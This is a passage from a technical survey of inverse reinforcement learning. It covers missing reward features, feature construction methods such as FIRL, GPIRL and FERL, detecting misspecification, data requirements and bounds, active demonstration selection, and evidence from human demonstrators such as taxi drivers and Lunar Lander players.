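R(s) = w·φ(s) + ε(s),

where ε(s) is the residual, the part of the reward that the features miss. They state that the learner's performance falls short of the demonstrator's by at most an amount of the order of the largest absolute residual, ‖ε‖∞.

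If the learner matches the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly, both receive the same return from the linear part of the reward. Their total returns can differ only because of the residual ε, whose discounted sum has absolute value at most ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) for any policy. The learner's return therefore falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), which is 20 times the largest absolute residual when γ = 0.9.

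In the lorry example, the right lane is worth −2 with a lorry and 1 without. A right-lane weight of −0.5 minimizes the largest residual on the original road, which is then 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 30, which is more than the difference of 19 between the best and worst policies. The bound is informative only when the missing features matter little. The actual shortfall is much smaller, since a learner that uses the right lane as often as the driver does, but on randomly chosen stretches, earns 1.65 less than the driver.

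It also applies only where the learner can match the demonstrator and, like the original guarantee, does not limit how wrong the inferred weights can be. On a road with lorries in the left lane, the learner has no demonstrations to match, so it must plan with its weight of −1.51. The residual is −3 when a lorry is in the left lane, a situation that does not occur on the original road.

Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every state and action could represent any reward. This would remove the residual, but the learner would have to estimate many more weights from the demonstrations. In their gridworld tests, the learner needed fewer trajectories when they specified in advance which of the 64 regions carried a reward.

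### Building features from simpler ones

Sometimes the learner measures everything relevant but lacks a feature that combines the measurements in the right way. Suppose a driver likes to go fast except near police cars. A linear reward with one weight for speed and one for nearby police gives the same bonus for speed everywhere, so it cannot represent this preference. It can if we add a feature that equals 1 only when the car is both fast and near police. With a weight of 1 on speed and −2 on the combined feature, going fast is worth 1 away from police and −1 near them.

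Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called FIRL that finds such combinations. It starts with a large collection of component features and, as Levine and colleagues describe it, builds logical conjunctions of those relevant to the demonstrator's policy. They tested it on a simulated highway with two demonstrators, a "lawful" driver who avoids speeding in the right lane and an "outlaw" who avoids speeding near police cars. These are the results for the lawful driver:

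| Method | Mispredicted actions | Distance from demonstrator's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

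The results for the outlaw were similar, with distances of 0.027 for FIRL, 0.096 for maximum margin planning and 0.164 for Abbeel and Ng's method. With both linear methods, the car drove at less than half the demonstrators' speed. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a mixture of policies, not to the best policy for any single inferred reward.

MMPBoost extends maximum margin planning by training decision trees on the existing features and using the trees as new features. This made almost no difference here. Levine and colleagues attribute the failure to the many irrelevant features, because MMPBoost can construct features but can't select among them. Starting it with a single speed feature made its average speed match the lawful driver's exactly. However, the videos show it sometimes speeding in the right lane, so it had not learned the rule.

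### Flexible rewards and their cost

FIRL assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined nonlinear rewards with the maximum entropy model, which allows for mistakes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Their method, GPIRL, uses one to make states with similar features likely to have similar rewards. In its basic form, the similarity between states i and j is

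k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = v exp( −½ Σₘ λₘ (xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ)² ),

where xᵢₘ is the value of feature m in state i, v sets the overall variation in reward and λₘ is the relevance of feature m. If λₘ is zero, the reward ignores that feature. GPIRL looks for rewards and relevances that make the demonstrations probable, with a penalty that favours few relevant features.

One test used 32 by 32 grids with coloured objects scattered across them. The reward was positive near both of two particular colours, negative near only the first and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, GPIRL learned rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward. Linear maximum entropy IRL could not represent the combination of colours. FIRL could, but it learned an overly complex reward that made the demonstrator's mistakes optimal.

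On simulated highways, the demonstrator drove fast but slowed down near police. With discrete features, GPIRL did only modestly better than the older methods on the training highways, but much better on new ones. Levine and colleagues concluded that the older methods had found a reasonable reward but had expressed it in terms of the wrong features.

Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods, and expected maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when good linear features are available. The true rewards also depended only on quantities that GPIRL could observe. If the data don't include the positions of lorries, no combination of the other features will reliably show that the driver avoids lorries.

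The neural-network versions of maximum entropy IRL, in use by 2016, removed the need to choose features by hand. But Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that a flexible model can fit many different rewards to the same demonstrations, so it needs more data, and more varied data, to find the right one. For example, someone who guides a robot's cup around a laptop may want to protect the laptop, but the path also fits a preference for curved movements. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, found that maximum entropy methods learn rewards that overfit the demonstrations and give poor guidance in states the demonstrations don't cover.

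Recording the lorries would help the motorway learner, but only about 10 stretches in 100 have an empty right lane and so show what the driver thinks of the lane itself. If the right lane always contained a lorry, the learner could not separate the driver's preference about lorries from the preference about the lane, however many stretches it observed and however flexible the reward. It would need outside information. *Masked IRL* (2025), for instance, combines demonstrations with language instructions that indicate which parts of the situation matter.

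### Teaching a robot the missing feature

Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people teach the robot missing features directly, before it learns how much each one matters. Their method, feature expansive reward learning (FERL), uses "feature traces". For example, to teach a robot arm about a laptop, a person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature should be highest, and moves it away until the feature should be lowest.

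A neural network φ then learns to give earlier states in a trace higher values than later ones. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, the loss is

−log[ exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))) ].

A second term encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Traces averaged 31 states, and a single movement of that length gives the network 465 ordered pairs to compare.

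Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on a robot arm with seven joints. In each of three tasks, the robot knew one relevant feature and one irrelevant one, the tilt of a coffee cup. It lacked a second relevant feature of equal weight:

- In the first task, the missing feature was horizontal distance from a laptop.
- In the second, it was height above the table.
- In the third, it was distance from a person, who needed more room in front than at the side.

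For FERL, an expert taught the missing feature with up to ten traces and then pushed the arm to correct its path. A neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL instead received the raw positions, the known features and up to ten full demonstrations, which averaged 61 states each. Across 10,000 test positions, FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. Its error fell steadily as the expert added traces, but the error of maximum entropy IRL did not fall steadily with more demonstrations. FERL's rewards also led to better paths between 100 randomly chosen pairs of start and goal positions.

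Maximum entropy IRL received more data points, but the two methods received different information. A trace isolates one feature and includes states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as a cup directly above a laptop.

FERL's advantage depended on how well people taught the features. Twelve novices with technical backgrounds gave traces by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When only one feature was missing, FERL learned better rewards from their traces than maximum entropy IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, the novices' traces gave no reliable advantage. With expert traces, FERL did better than maximum entropy IRL on rewards with two or three features, but maximum entropy IRL also learned the simplest reward, based only on height above the table, once it had enough demonstrations. The experimenters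 told the novices which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can work out which features a robot is missing.

Feature traces can also contain misleading correlations. Because of this, Bobu and colleagues had trouble training on positions and orientations together, and used only one or the other for each feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) tested a scene in which the robot's movements could not show whether a feature concerned the laptop or its surroundings. When people corrected only the robot, every model learned high values around the initial positions of the laptop and a cup. When people moved the laptop instead, they broke the correlation, and one of the models learned a feature similar to the true one.

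A robot may also have the right feature but too little evidence about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Little variation suggests that the person was controlling the feature. Wide variation suggests that the demonstrations may not have covered it properly, but it can also mean that the person doesn't care about it, so the robot explains which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations of them. The robot can't calculate the variation of a feature it doesn't have.

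### Noticing that no available feature fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed detecting a missing feature by inferring β together with the weights. They assume that a person chooses a path x with probability

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) is the total of each feature along the path and θ is a list of cost weights of length 1. Fixing the length settles the scale of the weights, so the learner can infer β. If some set of weights explains the path well, the posterior favours those weights with a high β. If none does, the posterior spreads across all the weights at low values of β.

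Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| Instruction | Relevant feature in the model? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Correct weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Avoid your own body | No | No clear weights, and the lowest β |
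| Avoid your own body, from a different starting position | No | Laptop avoidance with a high β from some demonstrations, and the lowest β from others |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a typical demonstration, but correct weights from all 12 together |

The third row shows how the test can fail to detect a missing feature. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong aim. A high β shows that the available features can explain the behaviour, but not that the person was considering those features.

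The last row shows the opposite error. Under the robot's definition of the table feature, the best path takes the cup straight down and then keeps it just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, which is a natural way to follow the instruction but counts as noisy under that definition.

When someone pushes a robot to correct it, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

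Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty on effort. For example, a push that is mostly sideways but lowers the cup slightly is an inefficient way to lower it, so the robot infers a low β and changes its weights only a little.

In another study, twelve people corrected either the height or the tilt of a cup. Estimating β produced significantly smaller errors than fixing it when the robot's model lacked the feature they were correcting, but not when the model had it. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β, but didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. Discounting a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong preference, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted. With FERL, the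 robot requests feature traces when β̂ falls below a threshold.

### A missing feature or a faulty demonstrator?

A low β does not reveal whether the features or the model of the person is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two. If u is something that affects the demonstrator's choices but is missing from the learner's data, the learner observes only the average

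π̄(a | φ) = Σᵤ P(u | φ) π(a | φ, u).

A demonstrator who ignores u but chooses each action with these average probabilities produces the same data. On the road where lorries are equally likely to be in either lane, the driver uses the right lane 55 per cent of the time. So does a driver who ignores lorries, has the same preference for the right lane and chooses with a β of 0.20. If the data don't include the lorries, the first driver can't be distinguished from the second, who is more careless.

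The driver's behaviour on the original road has at least three explanations.

| Explanation | Right-lane use, original road | Right-lane use, no lorries |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the right lane but avoids lorries | 18% | 73% |
| Ignores lorries and dislikes the right lane | 18% | 18% |
| Ignores lorries and prefers the right lane, but keeps left out of habit on 75% of stretches | 18% | 18% |

Observing the driver on a road without lorries would distinguish the first explanation from the other two, if the learner included that test. It would not distinguish the second from the third, even though a car would need to use a different lane under each to serve the driver well.

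A more flexible reward can make the problem harder to notice. With enough features, some weights will fit even a clumsy demonstration, as FIRL's reward did in the coloured-object grids, and β will stay high. Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data, so that a single wrong reward is less likely to explain all of it. More varied data would help with the driver who avoids lorries, but not with the one who keeps left out of habit, because a dislike of the right lane would explain that driver's choices wherever the lorries were.

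## Experiments with few demonstrations

The motorway learner was missing a feature, but it also had little data, since only about one stretch in ten had an empty right lane. Frequencies in a small sample can differ from the demonstrator's true ones, and the sample may leave out states that matter later. More demonstrations of the same kind reduce the sampling error but may never reach the missing states.

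### Sampling noise and unvisited states

Suppose a learner watches the first steps of 20 walks in the gridworld. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 and a mud weight of −0.5, and the learner knows β and the goal's weight of 1.

| Muddy first steps in 20 walks | Probability | Best-fitting mud weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | No finite value |
| 1 | 38% | −0.50 |
| 2 | 19% | −0.42 |
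| 3 or more | 7% | −0.36 or closer to zero |

In more than a third of samples, nobody steps into the mud, and in those samples the fit keeps improving as the mud's weight is lowered. The typical error is about 0.05 with 100 walks and about 0.005 with 10,000.

Unvisited states are a different problem, because more demonstrations may not help the learner determine their rewards. If we add a seventh cell to the right of the upper right one, a demonstrator that never makes mistakes walks past it on every detour. The learner can infer that the cell's reward is below 0.19, the value at which stepping aside would be worthwhile, but it can't distinguish a reward of 0.1 from one of −50, however many walks it watches. If a wall separated the cell from the rest of the grid, the learner could infer nothing about the cell's reward from the walks.

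### How many demonstrations a guarantee requires

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng calculated how many trajectories are enough to control the sampling error in their apprenticeship algorithm. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of m such totals is far from its expected value. Applying it to all k features at once shows that

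m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for the learner to earn within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 64 features, δ = 0.1 and a scaled error ε(1 − γ) of 0.1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return, the first factor in the bound is 128/0.01 = 12,800 and the logarithm is 7.155. Their product gives about 91,600 trajectories.

Much of this requirement comes from the factor k. Abbeel and Ng control the Euclidean distance between two lists of 64 feature totals, so each total must be eight times as accurate as it would need to be alone, which takes 64 times as much data. Syed and Schapire (2007) instead limit the largest single error. Brown (2020) states their bound in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with 18 in place of 2k, which lowers the requirement to about 12,900.

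Abbeel and Ng's own experiment needed far fewer trajectories than the bound requires. In their 128 by 128 grids, each of the 64 regions had a one in ten chance of carrying a reward. On average over 20 random grids, a few trajectories were enough to approach the demonstrator's performance with all 64 features, and fewer still with only those that carried a reward. A typical grid would have about six rewarded features, and for that number the bound requires about 5,700 trajectories.

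The bound is so much higher because it must hold even when features vary as widely as possible and estimation errors fall exactly where the true weights are largest. The experiment also favored the algorithm by scoring only the best policy in the final list, which a real learner cannot identify.

Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with simpler ways of copying the demonstrator. One method repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell where it had seen one and moved randomly elsewhere. Because the grid had 16,384 cells, this method needed many more trajectories than their algorithm. Two other methods learned a single rule for choosing actions in each region. They did better than direct copying when there were few trajectories, but never reached the demonstrator's level because good behaviour varies within a region. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm instead gives each region a reward weight, which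 applies to all 256 of its cells, and then plans what to do in each cell. Its advantage depends on the regions being the right features.

### Margin and maximum entropy methods

Feature-matching methods try to match the sample averages. If one walk in five happens to cross the mud, the projection and max-margin algorithms aim for a policy that crosses it on one run in five, four times the demonstrator's true rate. This happens in about a fifth of samples of five walks. There may also be no policy that achieves the averages, in which case, as Abbeel and Ng point out, the algorithm can only come close to them.

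Maximum entropy IRL has trouble estimating weights for features that never appear in the demonstrations. If five demonstrated walks all avoid mud, the model still gives some probability to muddy paths at any finite weight, so every fitting step lowers the weight on mud. When each cell has its own feature, the same thing happens to every cell the demonstrator could have visited but did not. A penalty on large weights or a limit on the number of fitting steps stops the decline at a value that depends mostly on the researcher's settings. If a cell is unreachable in the model, its weight has a gradient of zero and stays at its initial value.

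### When a prior helps

A Bayesian prior supplies information missing from the demonstrations. The next table gives the mud weight at the posterior's peak for a learner with a Gaussian prior, again using only first steps.

| Prior on the mud's weight | 5 walks, 0 muddy | 100 walks, 5 muddy | 1,000 walks, 50 muddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No finite value | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Centre −0.5, standard deviation 0.2 | −0.56 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
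| Centre 0, standard deviation 0.2 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| Centre 0, standard deviation 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.46 |

With five walks, the good prior gives an estimate close to the truth, while the confident wrong prior gives one that produces a route straight through the mud. More data reduces the harm, but slowly if the prior is narrow. The harm would never disappear if the prior gave zero probability to weights below, say, −0.2. Even a correct prior may not improve the resulting policy, as Choi and Kim's comparison showed.

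The 2024 ValueWalk experiments show how much the posterior also depends on what the learner knows about the environment. Bajgar and colleagues used a nine-cell grid with an obstacle worth −30 between the start and the goal. The learners saw 50 steps, none onto the obstacle, and had a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 for each cell's reward.

ValueWalk, which used the movement rules, assigned nearly all its posterior probability to the obstacle having a lower reward than the two cells below it. The demonstrator avoided the obstacle even though going through it was shorter, which was evidence that its reward was low. PolicyWalk gave the same posterior to within sampling error. AVRIL, the variational method, did not use the movement rules and rated the obstacle no lower than most other cells. Its posterior was also so narrow that the true rewards of both the obstacle and the goal were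 extremely unlikely under it. A version of AVRIL that used the movement rules corrected the obstacle's relative rating.

### Control tasks with 1 to 15 trajectories

Bajgar and colleagues then tested ValueWalk on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. They gave it 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories and scored its policy on 300 new episodes. They compared it with methods including AVRIL, behavioural cloning and energy-based distribution matching, an imitation method designed for fixed data sets. ValueWalk and AVRIL both came close to the demonstrator's performance with 15 trajectories, but ValueWalk reached that level with fewer.

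Predictions on 100 unseen trajectories suggest why. As ValueWalk received more data, it gave higher probability to the demonstrator's actions and became less uncertain. In the spacecraft task, AVRIL was overconfident when it had the least data. Its average log-probability for the demonstrator's actions was about −10, or a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for a typical action, whereas guessing uniformly among the four actions would give −1.39. ValueWalk's prior had some help, though, because Bajgar and colleagues chose how smooth the reward should be based on how much the features changed from step to step in the demonstrations.

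More recent results also show that small samples reduce performance modestly. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports average returns over five random seeds on three simulated robots.

| Robot | 10 trajectories | 3 trajectories | 1 trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,540 | 3,502 | 3,238 |
| Hopper | 886 | 893 | 749 |
| Walker2d | 1,526 | 1,144 | 1,152 |

Reducing the number of demonstrated trajectories from ten to one lowered the return by between 9 and 25 per cent. These scores are for the task the demonstrator performed. A learner can do well on that task without knowing the reward of anything the demonstrator avoided.

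### Bounding the loss from a few demonstrations

A learner with little data could at least estimate how bad its policy might be. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with samples from a Bayesian posterior. Their method fixes the sum of the absolute weights at 1, so that the size of a loss has a meaning, and then works as follows:

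1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, calculate how much value the policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest and report the one at position Nα + 1.645√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, this is the 961st loss. This α means the bound should cover 95 per cent of the posterior, or 950 of the 1,000 samples. The extra 11 places allow for the finite number of samples and give 95 per cent confidence that the reported loss is high enough.

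Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 by 9 grids with eight features and optimal demonstrators. They compared it with a bound based on Syed and Schapire's analysis, applying both to policies from the projection algorithm.

| Demonstrations | Bound from the posterior | Bound from Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The bound in the right-hand column gives no information, because no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. Lowering that bound to 0.94 would take 23,146 demonstrations. The posterior bound exceeded the true loss in 98 per cent of grids.

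The older bound holds for any reward that is linear in the features, whereas the reliability of the posterior bound depends on how well the prior and likelihood fit the problem. Both fit well here, because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, and set β to 100 in the likelihood for demonstrators who made no mistakes.

They also tried demonstrators who took a random action 20 per cent of the time. With an assumed β of 50, the bound was often below the true loss. With values above 1 and up to 10, it was highly accurate and still tighter than a worst-case bound based on feature totals. The bound fails at large β because the model treats mistakes as extremely unlikely. If an action's value is 0.2 below that of the best action, a demonstrator with β = 50 is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to take the best action. A few random steps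 therefore force the posterior towards rewards under which those steps are nearly optimal. With β = 10 the ratio is only about 7, so the posterior can still favour rewards under which they are mistakes. Setting β too low is safer than setting it too high, but it makes the bound looser.

A driving test shows what the likelihood adds when there is only one demonstration. The demonstrator drove for 100 steps, changing lanes at random and avoiding collisions. Brown and Niekum then ranked three policies by their bounds.

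| Policy | Collisions | Bound from feature totals | Bound from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The bound from feature totals is the largest difference between the policy and the demonstration on any one feature. It ranked the safest policy last because that policy used the right lane much more than the demonstrator did. The posterior accounted for what the demonstrator did when a car was in the way, and ranked all three policies correctly.

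### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A learner that can request demonstrations can ask for ones that provide missing information. An optimal walker's detour shows only that the mud's weight is below −0.171. If the researcher blocks the upper middle cell and the walker crosses the mud, the weight must also be above −0.9, which a hundred more walks in the original grid would not have shown.

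Active IRL methods choose such questions automatically, but they need a good measure of how useful each question would be. Brown asks about the state with the highest bound on the policy's loss, and can stop once that bound is low enough. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a high loss from one state may be due to a choice at a later state, where a question would be more useful.

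They found a worse fault in a 2023 rule by Kweon and colleagues, which selects starting states from which the demonstrator's actions are hard to predict. One of their test grids has a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally good, so a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses at random and its actions remain unpredictable. The rule therefore keeps selecting the jail, even though demonstrations from there provide no information.

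Their own method, PAC-EIG, selects the demonstration that would reveal most about whether the current policy is making mistakes. It compares the policy's choice in each state with every alternative, and classes the choice as correct, approximately correct or incorrect. A choice is incorrect if it loses at least ε(1 − γ) compared with the alternative. If every choice loses less than that, the total discounted loss is below ε. The method ignores the jail, because no choice there can be a mistake. Bajgar and colleagues proved limits on the expected number of demonstrations the method needs, the first such guarantee for active IRL with demonstrators who make mistakes. It assumes that the learner knows β.

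Villin and colleagues choose between whole environments to learn a reward that works in all of them. After a warm-up that tries each environment in turn, the learner picks the one where behaviour would respond most strongly to the parts of the reward that are least certain. Their main theorem is that the worst loss across the available environments then falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate does not depend on the number of environments. Always taking the environments in turn has no such guarantee, because it uses demonstrations on environments that repeat what others have shown.

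In a test with 100 random mazes, active selection without the warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that taking turns reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who wanders evenly around such a maze shows that the ordinary cells are all equally good.

Villin and colleagues also took rewards learned from 100 demonstrations and tested them in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In one, the ten environments differed from each other about equally. In the other, some were nearly alike and some were very different.

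| How the learner chose environments | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Actively, without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Actively, after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| In turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments all differ from one another to the same degree, most of the gain comes from using more than one, and cycling through them works almost as well as actively selecting which to use. Active selection matters more when some environments are redundant. Neither method can reveal a part of the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in any of the available environments. The theorem for new environments has a separate term for the resulting error, which further demonstrations cannot reduce.

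### Demonstrations with gaps

Recorded trajectories may also have gaps, as when a vehicle loses its satellite signal. Methods that match feature totals undercount whatever happened in a gap. Bayesian IRL can still use the remaining steps, since its likelihood treats each action separately, but it doesn't use the two ends of the gap to infer the route between them.

Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, use that information in a maximum entropy model. For the current reward, they calculate how often a driver who leaves the last point before the gap would pass through the first point after it. If routes never loop, this is the probability of reaching the second point from the first. The calculation includes every possible route but only requires solving a set of linear equations. One set can cover all the gaps in trips that share a destination.

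They tested this on 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road links, removing one continuous stretch from each trip. They scored the inferred reward by how probable it made the complete trips. Using the gaps made no visible difference compared with ignoring them when less than 40 per cent of the links were missing on average, but it helped considerably when nearly 90 per cent were missing.

A third approach, expectation maximisation, fills each gap with likely routes and then refits the reward. To save time, Mai and colleagues limited it to routes of at most five or eight links. When gaps were long, it did worse than ignoring the gaps, because the true routes were often longer than the limit. Filling in missing behaviour badly can therefore be worse than having less data. The gaps in this test fell at random. If signals failed mainly in tunnels, a learner that ignored gaps would have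 little evidence about how drivers feel about tunnels, however many trips it had.

### The error that more data leaves

A Bayesian learner assigned high probability to the wrong mud weight when the demonstrator habitually stepped into the mud on half of all walks. When the habit occurs on only 10 per cent of walks, a learner that doesn't account for it settles on a mud weight of −0.37 instead of −0.50.

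| Walks | Typical sampling error, no habit | Typical sampling error, with habit | Error caused by the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.13 |

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of walks, because chance variations in different walks tend to cancel. Adding walks doesn't remove the effect of the habit, which pushes every sample in the same direction. The habit also makes the estimate look more precise, since muddy steps are more common and their frequency is easier to measure.

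*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this for maximum causal entropy methods with linear rewards. With n trajectories, the KL divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the learner's model is, with high probability, at most

(the smallest divergence any permitted reward can achieve) + C/n,

where C does not depend on n. Earlier guarantees had 1/√n in place of 1/n, so cutting the second term to a tenth would have taken a hundred times as much data instead of ten. The first term stays the same however large n becomes. The paper's bound on the weights has a similar limit, because it measures the distance to the best-fitting weights, which need not be the demonstrator's own.

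The first term can be zero even when the inferred weights are wrong. In the habit example, it is zero for first steps because a mud weight of −0.37 predicts their frequency exactly. Active selection doesn't avoid the error in the weights, because the learner interprets the answers with the same behavioural model. A wrong temperature still affects Villin and colleagues' method for the same reason.

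## Evidence from real people and recorded decisions

In a simulation, the researcher sets the demonstrator's reward and can measure how far the inferred reward is from it. A real person's reward is unknown, so studies of people have to test inferred rewards in other ways.

Researchers can give people a task with a known goal and check whether a method recovers that goal. This measures the error directly, but only if people pursue the goal as the researcher defined it. In the robot arm experiments, for example, most people's idea of keeping a cup close to the table differed from the robot's definition.

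Researchers can also fit a reward to some of a person's choices and see how well it predicts the rest. They can do this with any recorded behaviour, including taxi journeys and hospital treatment, but this method tests the reward only in circumstances like those recorded.

Experts can also judge whether an inferred reward is plausible. A doctor would notice if it rewarded dangerously low blood pressure, but might be unable to say whether a weight should be 2 or 3.

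### Predicting taxi routes

The 2008 taxi study is an early example of judging rewards by how well they predict behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues modelled Pittsburgh's roads as a decision process with more than 300,000 road segments. They recorded 25 drivers for a total of over 3,000 hours in 12 weeks, fitted one reward for all of them, and predicted each test route from its start and destination.

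Maximum entropy's predicted routes matched an average of 78.8 per cent of the distance driven per trip, but they matched at least 90 per cent of the distance on only 53 per cent of trips. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from August 2026, overstates this result by reporting that the method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of paths.

Much of the score also depends little on the inferred reward. The travel-time model learned nothing from the drivers, yet it matched 72.4 per cent of the distance. On 43 per cent of trips, it matched at least 90 per cent.

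Even perfect predictions would not show that the reward was right. Suppose drivers care only about time, and we add a bonus to the reward for every mile driven north and an equal penalty for every mile driven south. All routes between the same two points cover the same net distance north, so the change adds the same amount to each route's reward and leaves every prediction unchanged. This is potential shaping, with a potential that increases towards the north. Ziebart and colleagues' method cannot learn such a reward because its 22 features don't include direction, but the GPS records are equally consistent with both rewards. The difference would matter if a car used the reward to choose a destination.

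The features also leave out traffic, so if drivers avoid jams on main roads, the learned reward will penalize the main roads themselves. In a short abstract describing the project, Ziebart and colleagues promised only that the learned policy would earn nearly as much reward as the driver, even when the exact reward function could not be recovered.

Later studies used far more data. According to the survey, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. More trips reduce sampling error, but they would not reveal a reward for net distance travelled north, because that distance is the same for every route between the same two places.

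### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues used a task with a known goal in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with a small set of actions, which made it easier to control. The researchers pooled the recorded games and used behavioural cloning to train a policy that imitates the players. The cloned policy handled gravity badly and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was away from the centre.

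The only unknown was the pad's horizontal position, as in the simulated version of the game. The learner assumed that the demonstrator followed the cloned policy with probability α and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As α increased, both the KL divergence between the demonstrator and the assumed model and the error in the inferred position fell. Hong and colleagues saw no sign that small errors in the model led to large errors in the reward. They found the same relationship when they kept the near-optimal model and gradually moved the demonstrator from near-optimal play to the cloned policy.

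Part of this result follows from the design, because mixing in more of the demonstrator's policy cannot increase the divergence, and at α = 1 the model and the demonstrator are identical. The experiment's new finding is that the reward error also fell between the two ends.

The inferred reward may improve much more slowly than the learner's model of the demonstrator. Suppose the walker steps into the mud out of habit on half of all walks, and the learner knows β and the goal's weight but not the mud's weight, which is −0.50. The learner's model follows the walker's real behaviour with probability α and that of a Boltzmann demonstrator with probability 1 − α.

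| α | KL divergence | Inferred mud weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 |

By α = 0.75 the divergence has fallen by 97 per cent, but the error in the weight has fallen by only 41 per cent.

The learner's data came from the cloned policy, not from the ten players, and pooling the games blurs the differences between players. To build the better model, Hong and colleagues needed games where they knew the pad's location. Someone studying people's own goals would have no such games.

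### How people's demonstrations differ from a program's

Most comparisons of imitation methods use demonstrations from a trained program. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested whether the conclusions also hold for human demonstrations. They trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices in methods like GAIL, which train a policy to behave so that a classifier can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrations. They had demonstrations from both people and a program for two tasks, in which a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door or hammers a nail.

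The human demonstrations differed in several ways:

- People sometimes paused, perhaps to think, so the most common action in a state could be to do nothing.
- Their next action could depend on more than the current state.
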